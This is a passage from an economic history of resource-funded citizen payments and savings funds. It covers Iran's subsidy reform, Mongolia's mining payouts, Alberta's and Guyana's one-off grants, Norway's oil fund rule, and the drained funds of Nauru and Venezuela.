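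Just before the reform, the deposits covered 61 million people, about 80% of the population. People who had missed the deadline could still apply, and by May 2011 over 70 million people, about 95%, had registered. No serious unrest followed. Bolivia and Pakistan also tried to raise energy prices at about the same time, but gave up after mass opposition.

Cash was only one reason for the calm. Guillaume and colleagues describe how the government also controlled the prices of most products, stockpiled staple goods and publicly warned people not to protest. Their account is detailed but not independent, since one of them, Farzin, was the deputy minister in charge of the reform.

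### The funding gap

The reform law allowed the government to give households up to half of the net revenue from higher prices. Another 30% was for businesses, and up to 20% was for the government's own costs. In practice, the payments to households exceeded the entire revenue. In the Iranian year 2012/13, the programme took in 302.8 trillion rials and paid households 413.2 trillion, a shortfall of about 1.1% of national output. Half of that revenue would have paid for only about 167,000 rials per person a month.

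The government printed money to cover the difference. This added to inflation, but probably less than other causes. A housing programme, also funded by printing money, cost nearly twice as much as the payments' deficit over three years. The energy price increases had already pushed inflation to an annual rate of 40% within three months, and international sanctions then halved oil exports. By 2014 the rial had lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar.

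### How inflation reduced the payment

Prices rose by 120% between December 2010 and mid-2014, according to Salehi-Isfahani. *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform* (Tajmazinani, 2024) gives the official price index from May 2017. The table combines these figures and assumes no inflation in the three years between them. Prices did rise in those years, so the table's values from 2018 onwards are upper limits.

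| Date | Value of 455,000 rials in December 2010 prices | Share of original value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 455,000 | 100% |
| Mid-2014 | 207,000 | 45% |
| May 2018 | At most 190,000 | 42% |
| May 2019 | At most 126,000 | 28% |
| May 2020 | At most 104,000 | 23% |
| May 2021 | At most 71,000 | 16% |
| May 2022 | At most 51,000 | 11% |

The payment's purchasing power fell most sharply after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Its dollar value fell even more, because the rial fell faster than domestic prices rose. The payment was worth $13 in 2015. At the exchange rate of about 1.5 million rials to the dollar that Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026, 455,000 rials would be worth about 30 cents.

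The law did not index the payment to inflation, and later governments had little money to raise it. To keep up with prices, the payment would have had to reach about a million rials per person a month by mid-2014. That would have cost roughly 900 trillion rials a year, three times what the higher energy prices had brought in during 2012/13. Ahmadinejad's promise to multiply the payments by five persuaded some of his own supporters in parliament to block further energy price increases, which might have helped fund the larger payments.

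Energy prices therefore stayed fixed in rials too, and by mid-2014 fuel was more than half way back to its earlier low price relative to other goods. Families regained cheap energy as their cash lost value, so they lost less than the table implies. But the exchange of cheap energy for cash had largely been reversed, which favoured people who used a lot of fuel. Ahmadinejad's successor, Hassan Rouhani, raised energy prices in 2014 without offering extra compensation.

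### Attempts to exclude richer households

Officials had planned to pay only the poorest 30% to 50% of Iranians, then the poorest 70%. They dropped the idea because they could not verify reported incomes and feared angering the better-off, whose energy bills would rise the most. Instead, they encouraged the richest households not to apply. In 2014 Rouhani's government asked everyone to register again and urged people who did not need the money to decline it, but over 70 million signed up. A rich family that declined would have lost its payment without visibly affecting the budget.

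Rouhani's draft budget for 2018 went further and proposed ending the programme. Parliament rejected the proposal, which the IGC article suggests may have helped set off the urban protests of that winter. By then the payment had lost more than half its value to inflation, mostly without comparable resistance. This fits Pierson's view that inflation makes a cut easy to hide, although Iranians had many other reasons to protest.

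### Poverty and work

Poverty fell sharply in the programme's first years. With a poverty line of $5 a day, adjusted for Iranian prices, Salehi-Isfahani found these rates in household surveys:

| Iranian year beginning in March | Share of people in poverty | Rural share in poverty | Gini index of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.2% | 13.4% | 0.421 |
| 2010 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 0.415 |
| 2011 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 0.382 |
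| 2012 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.375 |

Real spending near the bottom of the distribution rose by 30% over these years, while median spending hardly changed and spending near the top fell by 7%. The rise near the bottom would be hard to explain without the payments, since the economy was stagnating.

The payments cannot explain the whole decline in poverty, because almost half of it came between 2009 and 2010, and people had access to the money only in the last three months of the 2010 survey year. The fall in inequality is better evidence of the payments' effect, because most of it came in 2011, the first full year of payments. Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour found in *Cash Transfers and Consumption of the Poor* that the money led poor families to eat more foods rich in protein and vitamins.

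Critics in Iran claimed that the payments made poor people stop working. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) tested this claim in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, using a survey of the same households in successive years. About 30% of households had registered late and received their first payment three months after everyone else. If the cash discouraged work, the late group should have reduced its hours relative to the early group between the winter of 2011, when only the early group had the money, and the winter of 2012, when both did. The economists also compared families by the size of the payment relative to their spending, since any effect should have been strongest where that share was largest.

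Neither method showed a reduction in hours or in the share of people working or looking for work. Women and self-employed men worked more, perhaps because the money paid for childcare or helped them expand a business. *Cash transfers and labor supply*, Mostafavi Dehzooei's dissertation, gives detailed estimates from an early version of the study. Among men aged 30 to 64, weekly hours in the late group rose by 1.3 relative to the early group, but the margin of error was over four hours, so the data do not rule out a fall of up to three hours. With the second method, which was more precise, an increase in the payment equal to 10% of a family's spending was associated with about 26 more minutes of work a week. But young wage-earners worked about nine hours less, possibly in part because some were studying.

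The late group is an imperfect comparison because its members expected the money and officials had promised to pay them for the missing months. Anyone who trusted that promise could have cut back on work immediately. The economists reply that poor families could not easily borrow against a future payment and had good reason to doubt the government's word. The study is better evidence than Alaska's on how people respond to a payment that is large compared with their income, but it covers only about the first year of the programme, so it cannot show how they would respond if the payment kept its value for decades. Iran also funded the payments by raising energy prices, which, unlike a higher income tax, does not directly reduce what people keep from an extra hour's work.

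### From cash to food credit

From 2018 the government sold cheap dollars to importers of food and other basic goods. By May 2022 importers were paying 42,000 rials for a dollar that cost almost 300,000 on the open market. Many profited by not passing on the full saving, and traders smuggled cheap food abroad. President Ebrahim Raisi's government ended the scheme for most of these goods and introduced a new cash payment. It again deposited the first payments in frozen accounts. Each person in the poorest 30% got 4 million rials a month, each person in the next 60% got 3 million, and the richest 10% got nothing.

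By the same price indices, 4 million rials in May 2022 bought at most about what 455,000 had bought in December 2010. The new payment roughly restored the original value for the poorest group, but the government again fixed it in rials. Parliament had asked for vouchers that would buy a set amount of food at September 2021 prices, which would have protected people against further inflation, but the electronic system was not ready, so the government paid cash. Before the next change, in 2026, the value of the 3 million rials had fallen from about $10 to $5, and RNA News reported that a funding shortfall was disrupting payments.

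Iran fought a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, and over the following months the rial lost 60% of its value. Protests broke out on 28 December. A week later the government announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials per person, about $7, initially for four months. It would fund the credit by ending access to cheap dollars for importers of most goods that still had it, except wheat and medicines, according to the Financial Tribune. People could spend the credit only on certain goods, so it was a voucher rather than a cash transfer. It would buy about 100 eggs or a kilogram of red meat, according to Annahar's *Iran announces $7 monthly payment amid protests over economic crisis*. For a family of four it equalled roughly 28% of the minimum wage, less than half the proportion that the cash payments equalled in 2011.

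The credit did not end the protests, which security forces crushed with great violence. MERIP (2026) argued that withdrawing the cheap dollars made prices rise even faster and left households to bear the cost. In February, food prices were 105% higher than a year earlier. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of that month, and a later US naval blockade added to the economic pressure.

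In October the government prepared to increase the credit by 5 million rials. Asgari (2026) complained in *Criticism of the 500,000-Toman Coupon Increase amid Triple-Digit Inflation*, an article on an Iranian news site, that the increase would not buy one chicken. In *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion*, published by Iran News Update, a site hostile to the government, Miller (2026) wrote that the increase was late and that 15 million people might lose the credit under tighter rules. By late November annual food inflation was above 113%, and the government had begun letting people borrow against their future benefits, according to *Iran Turns to Advance Payments of Welfare Benefits* (Hakam, 2026).

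### Consent to reform and the fixed promise

In 2011 the IMF judged that Iran had contained inflation after the reform, and expected the reform to reduce poverty. But the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) concluded that inflation and the fall of the rial had significantly undermined progress. Both judgements are reasonable for the years they cover. The payment helped the government introduce very large price increases peacefully, and depositing it before prices rose seems to have mattered. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices overnight without depositing compensation first, and protests spread across the country. Iranians were also poorer and angrier by then, so the lack of an advance deposit can explain only part of the different response.

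The reform did not win lasting acceptance of higher energy prices. Salehi-Isfahani thinks the main mistake was promising payments that exceeded the reform's revenue, and recommends that such payments be self-financing. Tajmazinani recommends indexing them to inflation. Indexation alone would have made Iran's deficit much larger, but without it, even a smaller payment that the government could afford would have lost its value.

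The 2010 law came close to combining the two ideas. It required fuel prices to reach at least 90% of Persian Gulf export prices within five years, so revenue should have risen as the rial fell. A payment set at half of that revenue would have risen too, but only if politicians were willing to keep raising fuel prices. By 2014, meeting the target would have meant roughly tripling the rial price of petrol when many families were already struggling, and parliament refused to approve further increases.

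## Mongolia's and Alberta's payouts from boom revenue

Iran's government paid households more than its higher energy prices brought in. Mongolia's politicians took a similar risk by promising every citizen a fixed sum before the country's biggest new mines had opened, and then borrowing to pay it. The universal payments stopped after almost two and a half years. The Canadian province of Alberta waited until it had a large oil and gas surplus before sending each resident C$400 in 2006, and it never repeated the payment.

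### Rival promises in Mongolia

Mongolia has about 3.5 million people and very large deposits of copper, gold and coal. As mining grew in the 2000s, the two main parties, the Democratic Party and the Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party (MPRP), began competing over how much of the money to hand out. In 2004 the Democrats promised 10,000 tugriks (about $8) a month for every child. The election forced the two parties into a coalition, which first paid 3,000 tugriks for children in larger poor families. It extended the payments to all children in 2006, when copper prices were rising and a new windfall tax on mining was raising money.

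*Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) is the fullest study of what followed. It draws on interviews with officials and academics in Mongolia and on focus groups in the capital and a rural district. In the 2008 campaign, the Democrats offered every citizen 1 million tugriks, about $855. The MPRP's leader, then prime minister, replied that the economy could not afford it, but his party soon offered 1.5 million. Neither party explained where the money would come from, and the larger promise would have cost 65% of that year's national output. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*, voters did not know whether they would get the money once or repeatedly, or even whether it would be cash.

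The MPRP won narrowly. After violent protests over alleged fraud, it formed another coalition with the Democrats, and the new government adopted the 1.5 million tugriks as policy. Copper prices then collapsed, and the IMF lent Mongolia money on condition that it end untargeted cash payments. By late 2009 copper had recovered, and the government had signed an agreement with foreign investors to develop Oyu Tolgoi, one of the world's largest untapped copper deposits. In November parliament created the Human Development Fund to collect mining income. The law required the fund both to save money and to pay it out, but set no limit on either.

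### The Human Development Fund

| Period | Recipients | Payment in tugriks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005–June 2006 | Children in poor families | 3,000 a month |
| July 2006–December 2009 | All children | 3,000 a month, plus 25,000 a quarter from 2007 |
| 2010 | All citizens | 70,000 in February, then 10,000 a month from August |
| January 2011–June 2012 | All citizens | 21,000 a month, about $17 |
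| From October 2012 | All children | 20,000 a month |

The campaign promise determined how much citizens received. In April 2010, when payments fell behind schedule, protesters pressed the government into agreeing to deliver 500,000 of the promised 1.5 million tugriks in cash by 2012, and the rest as benefits such as tuition fees and pensions. The universal payments in the table add up to 498,000 tugriks. Each year's budget fixed the fund's payout in tugriks, and the state had to pay that amount whatever the fund earned, according to Brookings' *Mongolia's Quest to Balance Human Development in its Booming Mineral-Based Economy*.

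In 2010 the payments cost 324 billion tugriks, almost twice what the fund collected from mining and about 11% of government spending, using the budget figures in the IMF's *Mongolia* (2011). In 2011, paying 2.8 million people 21,000 tugriks a month came to roughly 710 billion, or 18% of the spending the IMF projected for that year. IMF staff warned that the increase could raise food prices by as much as 10 percentage points. Officials agreed that the budget was risky but said they had to keep their campaign promise.

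The government covered the gap with income that the mines had not yet earned. Ivanhoe Mines, the lead investor in Oyu Tolgoi, paid $100 million in advance. This reduced what the company would owe later, leaving less money for future budgets. When work on the largest mines stalled, the government turned to Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state-owned coal company. In 2012 it moved $310 million from the company into the fund, which left the company technically insolvent. To keep operating, the company borrowed from the state development bank and sold future coal to its Chinese customer at a heavy discount.

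The Human Development Fund left debts of 1.07 trillion tugriks. Its successor, the Future Heritage Fund, was supposed to save mining income for later generations, but it did not finish paying off those debts until 2019. Mongolia's public external debt also rose from 31% of national output in 2010 to 48% in 2012. The payments contributed to that rise, but most of it probably came from the government's first international bond, for $1.5 billion in 2012.

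The payments helped poor people while they lasted. In 2011 they were worth 70% of what the poorest tenth of Mongolians would otherwise have consumed, compared with 5% for the richest tenth. Yeung and Howes estimated that without the money, 47% of the population would have been poor that year, instead of the actual 34%. Their method assumes that people spent all the cash and worked as much as before. It also leaves out any effect of the payments on prices, so the true benefit was probably smaller.

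### The end of universal payments

The universal payments ended in June 2012, the month of the next election. The government had told the IMF in early 2011 that they would expire after the vote, and by June citizens had received almost exactly the promised cash. In December 2011, parliament changed the election law to stop parties from campaigning on mineral-funded cash, and both main parties signed agreements to respect the ban. Neither party therefore had to match an offer from the other, unlike in Brazil, where competition between two candidates protected the higher family benefit in 2022.

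Mongolians protested whenever a payment was late, which suggests that recipients could organise. But support for the policy was weak. In polls by the Sant Maral Foundation, the share of people who wanted the state to distribute mining wealth directly fell from about 20% to about 10% between 2008 and 2014. By then state investment and long-term social spending were each about four times as popular as direct distribution. Because the polls showed which use people preferred, some who chose investment may still have been glad of the cash.

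The focus groups help explain the low support. For some of the poorest families the payment was the main source of income, while some richer people did not bother to collect it. Many participants thought the country could not afford the policy. Every interviewee reported that some recipients spent the money on alcohol, though Yeung and Howes had no data to test this.

The payment for children lasted longer. It returned in October 2012 and by 2014 reached over 99% of children at a cost of 1.5% of national output, according to Development Pathways. In 2017 Mongolia agreed to restrict it to the poorest as part of another IMF rescue, but the government restored universal coverage in 2019. The amount was still 20,000 tugriks a month, so seven years of inflation had reduced its value. In May 2020, a month before an election, the government announced a temporary increase to 100,000, which it justified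 as pandemic relief.

### Shares in a coal company

Mongolia also tried a form of universal basic capital. In 2011 the government gave each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the company whose money also funded its cash payments. Citizens could sell the shares only to the state, which bought many of them back around elections. Older people sold theirs for 1 million tugriks just before the 2012 vote. Before the 2016 vote, anyone could sell a third of their shares for about 300,000 tugriks, or 840 per share.

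About 1.08 million people, a third of the population, kept all their shares. The company repaid its debts in 2017 and became very profitable, and in 2020 each of these shareholders was due a dividend of 96,480 tugriks, about $34. That was 90 tugriks a share, so people who had sold in 2016 gave up a yearly income equal to about 11% of the sale price. Share ownership also led some citizens to watch the company more closely. A movement called "1,072 shares" demanded open shareholder meetings and detailed information about the company's performance. But the state still held almost 85% of the company and decided how much it paid out.

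Parliament restated the campaign ban in a 2019 election law, but the Natural Resource Governance Institute noticed a gap. The law bars parties from promising citizens gifts or shares from mineral revenue but does not mention dividends. A party could therefore still promise cash by giving people shares in state companies.

### The 2024 sovereign wealth fund law

In April 2024 Mongolia's parliament reorganised the country's mineral savings into three funds. The *Law of Mongolia on National Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Parliament of Mongolia, 2024) gives the Future Heritage Fund 65% of the mining royalties left after transfers to two other public funds, and requires it to invest the money in international markets. When mineral prices exceed the budget's assumption and the budget is in structural surplus, a Development Fund gets half of the extra revenue and spends it on development projects.

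The third fund, the Accumulation Fund, is the closest to a citizen dividend. It receives the state's mining dividends on a stake of up to 34% in each company. The government divides this money among individual savings accounts, one for each citizen, and adds interest. By law, people can use the money only for health, education and housing. The design corrects the main fault of the Human Development Fund, because the amount credited to each account depends on dividends companies have already paid.

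Mongolia's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection announced in *Every Citizen in Mongolia Now Has an Accumulation Account* that all 3.5 million citizens had an account after the government approved the rules in December 2024. The Accumulation Fund then held 497 billion tugriks, or about 142,000 tugriks ($40) per person. The Future Heritage Fund held eight times as much.

The first year's record was poor. *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation*, Surenkhuu's March 2025 policy brief for the Open Society Forum, mainly criticizes the government for spending before it had set up proper oversight. The government had used the Accumulation Fund to finance mortgages and planned a mortgage pool of 1.3 trillion tugriks. Borrowers benefit from such a pool immediately, while everyone else has only an electronic account balance. Eight years after its own law took effect, the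 Future Heritage Fund still had no board and had invested nothing abroad. Surenkhuu concedes that the delay had a financial reason. Mongolia pays more interest on its foreign debt than it could expect to earn on safe foreign assets, so repaying debt may be a better use of the money than saving it.

Mining income also remained unreliable. The World Bank (2025) found that this income had again supported a large expansion of public spending, and the IMF (2025) reported that budget revenue had fallen because coal exports dropped markedly in the first half of the year. By October the wealth fund had $1.4 billion in assets and was preparing to appoint independent board members, according to The Star's *Mongolia targets development, transparency with sovereign wealth Chinggis Fund* (2025).

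In June 2026 Mongolia's government was replacing its state mining group with a new wealth fund corporation. Adiya reports in *Inside Mongolia's Sovereign Wealth Fund Overhaul* that the citizen accounts are supposed to hold 10 million tugriks each by 2030, about $2,800. That is roughly 70 times the average balance at the end of 2024. In December 2024 the prime minister estimated that the Accumulation Fund would reach 18 to 20 trillion tugriks by 2030 if 14 very large projects went ahead. That would be less than 6 million for each of 3.5 million people. Politicians are again naming a sum per person before the mines have earned it, although this time the law does not oblige the state to borrow if the income falls short.

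### Alberta's Heritage Fund and the 2006 cheque

Premier Peter Lougheed's government set up the Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the year Alaskans voted to create their own fund, and put 30% of the province's oil and gas revenue into it. Ordinary law set these deposits, so any later legislative majority could change them. From 1982 the province spent the fund's investment income through its general budget. It halved the deposit rate in 1983 and ended regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed.

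Alberta's fund held about C$12 billion in 1987 and about the same in 2005, though Canadian prices rose by more than half in between. Its income helped pay for public services and kept taxes low in a province with no sales tax of its own. Residents benefited, but few could have said how much of their school or hospital the fund had paid for, so they had little reason to notice that it was shrinking in real terms.

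High oil and gas prices gave Alberta a surplus of more than C$8 billion in the 2005–06 fiscal year. In September 2005, with the province's debt paid off, Premier Ralph Klein announced a "prosperity bonus" of C$400 for each resident, including children. The cheques started going out in January 2006 and cost about C$1.4 billion. Part of the surplus was still a forecast when Klein announced the bonus halfway through the fiscal year, but the expected revenue came in and Alberta did not need to borrow.

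Like the US stimulus cheques, the bonus left residents with no continuing benefit to defend. It came from one year's surplus, and no law set a formula or date for another. It also had no connection to the Heritage Fund, so it gave people no reason to want the fund to grow. Hammond had intended Alaska's dividend to give residents that reason.

The fund could not have supported C$400 a year, because withdrawing 4% of its C$12 billion would have given each of Alberta's 3.3 million residents only about C$145. The rest would have had to come from current oil and gas revenue, and by 2008–09 the province was in deficit. Alaska could keep paying through deficit years because its dividend came from earnings on saved capital. When high energy prices brought Alberta another surplus, the province again designed a new temporary payment. In 2023 it paid C$100 a month for six months, mainly to older people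 and families with children, and excluded high-income households.

Alberta has since returned to saving. A 2023 change in the law keeps the Heritage Fund's investment income in the fund, and in January 2025 Premier Danielle Smith set a target of C$250 billion by 2050. The fund reached about C$30 billion in mid-2025, helped by a deposit from the previous year's surplus. To meet the target without further deposits, it would have to grow by almost 9% a year for 25 years, a high rate for a diversified fund. The province's 2025 budget forecast deficits for that year and the next two, so keeping the fund's income invested means borrowing more for public services, which governments in the 1980s were unwilling to do. The plan is meant to make the budget less dependent on oil revenue and does not include a dividend for residents.

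### Guyana's cash grants

Guyana, where offshore oil production began in 2019, is now making similar payments. In October 2024 President Irfaan Ali promised G$200,000 to each household, then within days changed the offer to G$100,000 (about US$480) for each adult citizen. Payments began the following month, less than a year before the September 2025 election, which Ali won. The 2026 budget provided for a second G$100,000 grant. Guyana also saves oil revenue in a sovereign wealth fund, but the government decides on each grant separately, so adults have no guarantee of a third grant if oil prices fall.

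## Norway's oil fund, which pays no dividend to citizens

Norway has built the world's largest sovereign wealth fund from oil and gas revenue and has never paid its citizens a dividend from it. The fund was worth more than 22 trillion kroner in October 2026 (Tollersrud, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, 2026), which is about $2.3 trillion, or some $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Residents benefit through the state budget, which uses the fund to help pay for pensions, hospitals and other public spending. Norwegian politicians have kept the fund growing for three decades without the constitutional protection that Alaska gives its own fund's principal.

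### From the oil field to the budget

Oil companies pay 78% tax on their profits from Norwegian fields, while other companies pay 22%. The oil companies can deduct what they invest, so the high rate falls mainly on windfall profits. The state also owns shares in many of the fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer.

Parliament created the fund in 1990, and all the state's net petroleum revenue now goes into it. The rest of the budget runs a deficit, which parliament covers each year with a transfer from the fund. The first deposit came only in 1996, because until then the deficit had used up all the oil money. Norway therefore saves only the oil money left after covering this deficit, whereas Mongolia promised to save and pay out money it had to borrow.

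Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund. It invests only abroad, to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating (Norges Bank Investment Management, *The fund*, 2017). If the state spent all its oil income at home, firms would compete for the same workers, wages and the krone would rise, and Norwegian exporters would lose customers. Investing abroad also makes it harder for politicians to steer the money to a struggling shipyard in their own district. The fund owns on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world.

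Under a fiscal rule, governments since 2001 have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation), averaged over time. Like Alaska's 5% limit, the rule is meant to preserve the fund's real value. The government first set the rate at 4% and lowered it to 3% in 2017 because it expected investments to earn less. The fund held about 8,500 billion kroner at the end of that year, so the change cut the yearly limit from about 340 billion to 255 billion.

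Investment returns now add far more to the fund than oil does. In 2025 the fund earned about 2,400 billion kroner and received just over 300 billion in net deposits, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. A stronger krone cut the fund's value by nearly 1,200 billion kroner but did not reduce what it could buy abroad.

### One year's numbers

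The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, part of the budget proposed in October 2025, shows how the rule works in a single year:

| | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Expected value of the fund at the start of 2026 | 20,500 |
| Limit at 3% | 615 |
| Planned use of fund money (2.8%) | 579.4 |
| State spending outside the petroleum sector | 2,164.5 |
| Share of that spending covered by the fund | 26.8% |

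The 579.4 billion figure leaves out temporary changes in revenue and spending. The expected cash transfer was only 452.2 billion, mainly because a change in tax collection would bring in extra money in 2026. The state expected 521.3 billion in net petroleum revenue that year, so the fund would receive 69.1 billion more than it paid out.

The government plans to spend a little less than 3% of the fund in normal years, because a recession may require extra spending and a fall in share prices makes the same number of kroner a larger percentage of the fund. The finance ministry estimates that spending 2.7% in normal years would average about 3% over the long run.

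In October 2026 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is about 108,000 kroner ($11,300) per resident, over nine times Alaska's 2026 dividend.

### Why the money goes to public services

Norway decided how to use its oil wealth before most of it had arrived. A 1974 government report proposed using the money to build a "qualitatively better society", meaning one with more equality and better public services, and warned against spending it too fast. Norway already had a broad welfare state and the taxes to support it, so the government could add oil money to programmes voters knew.

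The fund's contribution goes into the general budget, so the breakdown of total spending gives an idea of what it buys. The article *Er det dette skattepengane mine går til?* (Vigsnæs and Oppen, 2024; since updated for the 2027 budget) divides a taxpayer's payments among the state's expenses. About 35% goes to social insurance such as pensions and sick pay, 12% to local government, 11% to hospitals and 8% to defence. In those proportions, each resident's 108,000 kroner would include about 37,500 for social insurance and 11,800 for hospitals. These are averages, and a cancer patient gets much more in a given year than a healthy 30-year-old.

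Most advocates of a citizen dividend have been libertarians with little influence in parliament. They argue that the oil belongs to Norwegians as individuals, who can judge their own needs better than ministers, and that politicians with so much money will waste it. The concern about waste is more widely shared. In a 2025 bestseller, the economist Martin Bech Holte argued that easy access to the fund had made the state careless with money and the economy less productive. But critics of waste usually want lower taxes or stricter budgets rather than a dividend. Even the right-wing Progress Party, which campaigned for years to spend more oil money, mainly wanted tax cuts, roads and care for the elderly.

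Cost is probably the main reason the idea failed. If the state had paid out the 579.4 billion kroner planned for 2026 as dividends, it would have needed to raise other taxes by 37% to keep its services unchanged. Opponents can ask, as in Alaska, why the state should send people money and then tax it back. Raising the money through an income tax would favour people who earn little, but their gain would be less certain than in Alaska because Norway already redistributes a good deal through services and benefits, including a child benefit for all families. A sudden payment of 100,000 kroner to everyone would also raise demand in an economy with about 2% unemployment, causing the overheating the fund was designed to prevent.

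Norwegians can feel like owners of their oil fund without receiving a payment from it. In *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart* (Vigsnæs and Tjoflot, 2026), the state broadcaster NRK addressed its readers as part-owners of over 7,000 companies and let them look up the value of their share. Hammond thought Alaskans would need a yearly payment to take that kind of interest in their fund.

### What keeps the rule in place

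The fiscal rule is a political agreement that a simple majority in parliament could abandon at any time. The law on the fund requires only that money leave it through the state budget, with parliament's approval. This prevents a minister from withdrawing money without parliament's approval, but it does not limit how much parliament can withdraw.

The spending rule has lasted mainly because parties agree on it. Jens Stoltenberg's Labour government proposed it in 2001 with broad support, and governments of both left and right have followed it since. The Progress Party was its most prominent critic until it entered government in 2013. In 2017 the party's own finance minister, Siv Jensen, lowered the rate to 3%. Most recent governments have lacked a majority, and the present Labour one must negotiate with four other parties to pass its 2027 budget, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans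 to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026). Each party wants money for its own causes, which would normally push spending up. Because they have all accepted the limit, they have a reason to argue over shares of a fixed sum instead.

Overspending would also be easy to notice. The fund publishes its holdings in each company and shows its current value on its website. The government reports its planned withdrawal as a percentage of the fund, so any journalist can check the withdrawal against the fund's value. Pierson expected politicians to cut benefits in ways voters would not see, and the same reasoning suggests they will hesitate to drain a fund whose balance is public.

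Norwegians also trust one another and their institutions more than people in most countries do. In international surveys, about seven in ten say most people can be trusted. A voter who believes the next government will also respect the limit has less reason to demand the money now. But trust may be partly a result of well-run institutions such as the fund, so it is hard to say how much trust contributes on its own.

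Unlike Alaska, Norway also kept its income tax, so a government short of money can raise existing taxes rather than empty the fund. Non-petroleum taxes cover 72% of the state's non-petroleum spending.

Rising markets have made restraint easier. The fund has doubled in five years, and 2.7% of it is now worth twice as much as in 2016 after inflation, as Vigsnæs and Tjoflot reported. Politicians could therefore increase spending enormously while obeying the rule. They did show restraint, since they could have spent more, but a percentage limit is much harder to respect when the fund is shrinking.

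### Spending above the limit

Governments have exceeded the limit several times, including in the early 2000s, when share prices had fallen, and after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2020 the government expected to spend about 4.2% of the fund on ordinary services and pandemic aid. The final figure was lower, and by 2022 spending was back under 3%. The rule allows for this, because governments are supposed to spend more in a downturn and spread the effects of a large fall in the fund over several years. It sets no deadline for returning to 3%, so each return was a political choice.

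The fund was much smaller relative to the economy during the earlier episodes. By 2024 it was worth about 4.9 times mainland Norway's annual output, which excludes oil and shipping, according to the IMF's *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework* (2025). It covered 21.5% of state spending in 2024, rising to 26.8% in the 2026 budget. The Norwegian government acknowledges that this makes public finances more vulnerable to a lasting fall in share prices. Between February and April 2025 the fund lost over 2 trillion kroner, about as much as the state spends in a year, though it recovered within months.

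If a fund of 22,500 billion kroner lost a quarter of its value and did not recover, the 608.4 billion of fund spending planned for 2027 would amount to 3.6% of what remained. Returning to the rule's 3% would require about 100 billion a year in cuts or tax rises, nearly 5% of state spending. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advised Norway in 2026 to add a medium-term spending plan to the rule. This would make it harder for governments to take on permanent spending commitments after each good year on the stock market.

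A fall in technology shares could cause this. In June 2026 the fund's largest holding was the AI chip designer Nvidia, at 612 billion kroner, slightly more than the planned withdrawal for 2027. Norwegians therefore already receive a share of AI profits through their public services, and those services would suffer if profits fell short of investors' expectations.

### The dispute over ethical exclusions

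The sharpest recent conflict is over which companies the fund may invest in. Since 2004 an independent Council on Ethics has advised on which companies to exclude, such as those that make nuclear weapons or contribute to serious abuses. In 2025 the press revealed that the fund held shares in Israeli companies linked to the war in Gaza. The fund sold some of these holdings and excluded Caterpillar, an American firm whose machines the Israeli military used.

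Stoltenberg, by then finance minister, feared that the same reasoning would force the fund out of one of the largest American technology companies and reduce its returns. The Council's work on exclusions was paused in November 2025 while a committee reviewed the rules. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes what the committee proposed that October. The Council would still assess companies, but Norges Bank alone would decide whether to exclude them or try to change their behaviour. The fund could also invest in nuclear-weapon makers in allied countries that are recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

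The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, condemned the nuclear proposal. The Progress Party welcomed it, saying the fund should not be "an instrument of foreign policy" (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). The government planned to consult before deciding. Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator quoted by Tollersrud, warned that a weaker Council would invite more political pressure from inside and outside Norway. He has a point, because a minister could once answer a foreign government's complaint by referring to independent public advice, and under the proposal that advice would no longer be published.

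None of these parties wants to spend the capital, but their dispute shows that parties can agree on how much to withdraw and still disagree about how to invest. It also shows that deciding how to invest gets harder as public services come to depend on the returns.

### Funds that governments drained

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, once had savings per head that few countries could match. After independence in 1968, it put part of its phosphate income into a trust to support the islanders once the mines ran out. The trust's value fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to about A$138 million in 2002. Its managers had bought hotels and office towers abroad, several of which lost money, and Nauru also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. Governments kept spending as phosphate income fell and borrowed against the trust's properties to cover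 the gap. When Nauru could not repay the loans, receivers took over the best properties in 2004.

Bad investments made the loss worse, but borrowing against the trust was the more basic failure. A limit on withdrawals does not protect a fund if the government can pledge its assets to a lender. Nauru had little other revenue because it had no income tax until 2014. The public saw too few accounts to know how fast the money was disappearing. In 2015 Nauru started a new trust fund with foreign donors, who have seats on the committee that oversees it.

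Venezuela's stabilisation fund was created in 1998 for a different purpose, to save oil income when prices were high and release it when they fell. President Hugo Chávez's government changed the rules for deposits and withdrawals within months of taking office, and more changes followed. The fund held about $7 billion in late 2001 and less than $1 billion two years later. Some of the withdrawals were legitimate, since the country went through a coup attempt, an oil strike and a deep recession. But oil prices then rose for years and the government did not refill the fund. It sent the money to a new development fund outside the ordinary budget, which spent tens of billions of dollars with little public accounting.

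Norway's fiscal rule has survived without being law, while Venezuela's rules were ordinary law and did not survive, so legal form cannot explain the difference. Norwegian parties expected to alternate in power and had all accepted the limit, whereas Chávez inherited a fund from opponents he had promised to remove from power.

### Protecting capital and protecting payments

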